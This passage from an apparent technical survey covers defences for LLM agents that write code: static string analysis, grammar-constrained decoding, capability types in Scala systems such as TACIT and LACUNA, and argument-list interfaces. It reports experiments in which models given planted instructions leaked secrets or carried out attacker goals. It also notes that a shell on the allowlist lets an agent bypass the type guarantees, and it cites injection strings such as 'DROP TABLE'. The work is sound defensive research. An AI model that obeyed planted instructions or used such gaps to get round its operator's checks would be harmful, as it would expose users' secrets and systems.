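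Generated code may catch the exception that a failed cast throws and continue running. The proof still holds, because `name` keeps its old description, "any string", on the path through the `catch` block, and the checker rejects the program if it sends `name` from there.

If the inclusion check succeeds, the test inside `run` is redundant in theory. It's still worth keeping because it checks the string against an automaton in a single pass and would catch a forbidden string that the static check missed through a mistake in the analyser, such as the unsound operations that Kalita and colleagues found.

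### Constraining what the model writes

Grammar-constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is writing. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A parser tracks the output so far and sets to zero the probability of every token that the grammar doesn't allow next. For example, if an agent is writing a command that must match `ls( [a-z0-9]+)*` and has reached `ls dir0`, it can add lowercase letters, digits or a space, or stop, but it can't choose a token that contains a semicolon.

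*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that if the filter is exact, every completed output belongs to the grammar's language. This guarantee doesn't cover unfinished output, and a model may keep opening brackets, each one legal, until it reaches its token limit. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating, before generation starts, upper bounds on how far the parser is from a complete string. The decoder uses these bounds to avoid continuations it can't finish within the token limit, so the grammar accepts everything it outputs.

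When an agent sends finished commands, the filter can enforce the target grammar directly, but when the agent writes a program, the filter applies to the program's text. Program B is valid JavaScript, so a JavaScript grammar permits every token of it. Its text contains the expression `cmd + " " + name`, but the string this expression produces won't exist until the program runs, and part of it will come from a file the program hasn't read yet. Guaranteeing the program's syntax therefore doesn't guarantee the syntax of the strings it later builds.

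An operator could narrow the grammar for programs to allow only calls such as `run("ls dir0")`, with a complete permitted command between the quotation marks. Every command would then be safe, but the grammar would exclude Programs A, B and C. A more useful grammar might leave out `eval`, computed property names and anything else the string analyser has no rule for, so that the gate never has to reject a program for using them.

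Experiments suggest that narrowing the language in this way can make programs worse. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) extends the filter from syntax to types in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. It reports that the method more than halved compilation errors and consistently increased the share of programs that worked. But when Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on six models in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, they found that programs usually worked more often without it. With the model Qwen-2.5-32B at its least random setting, 82.3% of unconstrained solutions to one benchmark passed all their tests, compared with 72.3% of constrained ones.

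They trace the loss to valid code that the filter doesn't support. The filter would have rejected 982 of 4,231 compiling programs that a small model had written without constraints. In one case, the model began a call to `isPalindrome`, a function it would have defined further down. The filter blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as the built-in function `isNaN`, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

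Biagiola and colleagues then tested a complete grammar for TOML, a simple language for configuration files. The filter improved results by 2.5% to 54%, with the largest gain for the smallest model. When they removed features from the grammar, performance fell by up to 97% compared with the complete grammar. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model might adapt better. In TypeScript, training a model to write in the restricted language recovered part of the loss. Without such training, it may be better to let the agent write freely and return any rejected program with an explanation.

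Zhang and colleagues constrain references rather than whole programs. Their grammar changes as the model writes. Each declaration adds a name, and wherever the program refers to a variable, the filter permits only names that exist. A fixed context-free grammar cannot express this rule, for the same reason that it cannot require two copies of a file name to match. In one test, a small model could write any identifier as a column name, and all 90 SQL queries it produced named a column that didn't exist. The changing grammar makes this mistake impossible but reduces throughput by 10.6 to 17.8% compared with XGrammar, an existing decoding engine.

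In principle, the same mechanism could require a program to add outside text to a command only through variables that hold the result of a cast. That would amount to a type system applied during generation. Zhang and colleagues don't attempt this and leave the values of arguments to the model. *AGDecode* (2026) describes constraints on meaning as much more complex and time-consuming than constraints on syntax.

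Any such filter also needs access to the model's token probabilities. *Text2Model* (2026) checks its output against a grammar only after generation, partly because providers of closed models restrict that access.

### Types that limit what code can do

Like a string analyser, a type checker examines the finished program before it runs, but it can track permissions instead of text. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents write their actions in Scala 3. A capability is a value, such as a file handle, that lets code do something it could not do without a reference to that value. An experimental feature of Scala records in each type which capabilities a value of that type may use. For example, a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes a string and may use the file `f`, while one of type `String -> Unit` may not use any capabilities.

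The TACIT system wraps secret data in a container whose contents the agent can process only with functions that have no side effects. The agent can compute the length of a secret contract, for example, but the compiler rejects any function that would write the text to a file, print it or send it over a network. A restricted mode of the language also bans features that would let code bypass these checks, including reflection and unchecked type conversions.

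For external commands, the types guarantee much less. Apart from reading the file, Program B might look like this in TACIT:

```
requestExecPermission(Set("ls")) {
  exec("ls", List(name))
}
```

The compiler ensures that the program calls `exec` only where it has permission and cannot keep that permission after the block ends. But `name` is an ordinary `String`, so its type doesn't restrict its contents. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once an external program starts, the guarantee depends on the list of permitted commands. If the list includes a shell, the agent can write `exec("sh", List("-c", cmd))`, and the operator must again analyse the string `cmd`. Similarly, the types determine whether code may use the file system at all, while a run-time test rejects paths outside the permitted directory.

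In their main safety experiment, Odersky and colleagues tested whether two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, would leak secrets when given 120 combinations of ordinary tasks and planted instructions, and 11 requests to reveal secrets. Neither model leaked anything with the typed container. Without it, Claude leaked secrets in 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. This is good evidence that the types prevent leaks even when a model cooperates with the attacker, but the trials did not test whether agents could send harmful commands.

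Writing Scala did not reduce performance much. On a customer-service benchmark, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a software-repair benchmark, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) places the model's code inside a running Scala program. The program calls `agent[T](task)`, where `T` is the type of result it needs. The model writes code, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it at that point. If any part fails the check, none of it runs. In the paper's example, a balance is 100, and the model writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns text instead of a number. The compiler rejects both steps, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. A system that caught the error only at run time would already have subtracted the 50.

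This protection covers mistakes that the compiler can find. In the program that deletes a report before copying its replacement, both commands are strings and have the right type, so the compiler would accept the program. A run-time test could still stop it after deleting the report and before copying the replacement.

LACUNA's results depend heavily on how well a model writes Scala. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code on a research benchmark and 22.4% on retail customer-service tasks. With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rejected 89% on telecom tasks. DeepSeek solved 76.0% of 392 customer-service tasks. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par" with ordinary tool calling, which scored 90.0% in their table. In a test with planted instructions, attackers achieved their goal in 7 of 949 trials with one model and 1 of 949 with another. Types cannot stop an agent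 from misusing a permission it needs for its task.

### Sending arguments instead of text

TACIT's `exec` also uses a simpler remedy that doesn't depend on Scala. Like Node.js's `execFile`, it keeps the arguments separate from the command name, so no shell has to parse them.

Parameterized queries do the same for databases. In Zhu and Zeller's example, the program could send the fixed text `INSERT INTO hosts VALUES (?)` and pass the host name separately. The database parses the query without the name, so the attacker's quotation mark cannot end a value, and `DROP TABLE` is treated as part of a badly formed host name. Such a query is syntactically confined by construction, so no analyser needs to prove that it is.

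Argument lists also make the remaining analysis much easier. Program A becomes:

```
let args = [];
for (let i = 0; i < n; i++) args.push("dir" + i);
run("ls", args);
```

None of the compact domains could handle this command as a single string, because describing it required one repetition inside another. With the arguments in an array, the array holds the outer repetition, and the policy only has to require that each argument match `[a-z0-9]+`. If `i` prints as digits, character inclusion records that every argument contains `d`, `i` and `r`, and that any other characters are digits. This proves that each argument is non-empty and contains only permitted characters, so one of the domains that need the least computation is enough, provided the analyser can track what the program puts into the array.

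An operator can go further and replace commands with functions for particular tasks. In TACIT's airline example, the agent calls `cancelReservation(reservationId)` instead of writing a query. TACIT's library also has a method for listing a directory, and its strict mode blocks `ls` and similar file commands. Someone has to write these functions, and an agent can do only what they provide. Odersky and colleagues needed a few hundred lines of code for each customer-service domain.

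The table sets these methods beside the static inclusion check:

| Method | What it guarantees | When | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static inclusion check | every string the program could send is in the target language | before the program runs | false alarms; a complex analyser; rejection of code it cannot follow |
| Run-time membership check | no forbidden string gets through the checked function | as each string arrives | one parse per string; the program may stop halfway |
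| Grammar-constrained decoding | the completed program text follows a grammar | while the model writes | slower generation; worse programs if the grammar omits features the model uses |
| Capability types | the code uses only the permissions and data within its reach | before each piece of code runs | a typed library for the agent's tools; repeated attempts when code doesn't compile |
| Structured interfaces | outside text stays inside one argument or one value | at each call | new functions to write; less freedom for the agent |

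Some strings still need checking even when a program uses structured interfaces. An argument that begins with a hyphen may still act as an option, and a fixed query can be `DROP TABLE users`, so the policy has to cover the fixed text as well as the values. SQL placeholders can stand for values but not for table names, column names or sort direction, so a program that lets a user choose the sort column must build that part of the query as text. The column name usually comes from a short list in the code, which the domain of up to k strings can describe exactly.
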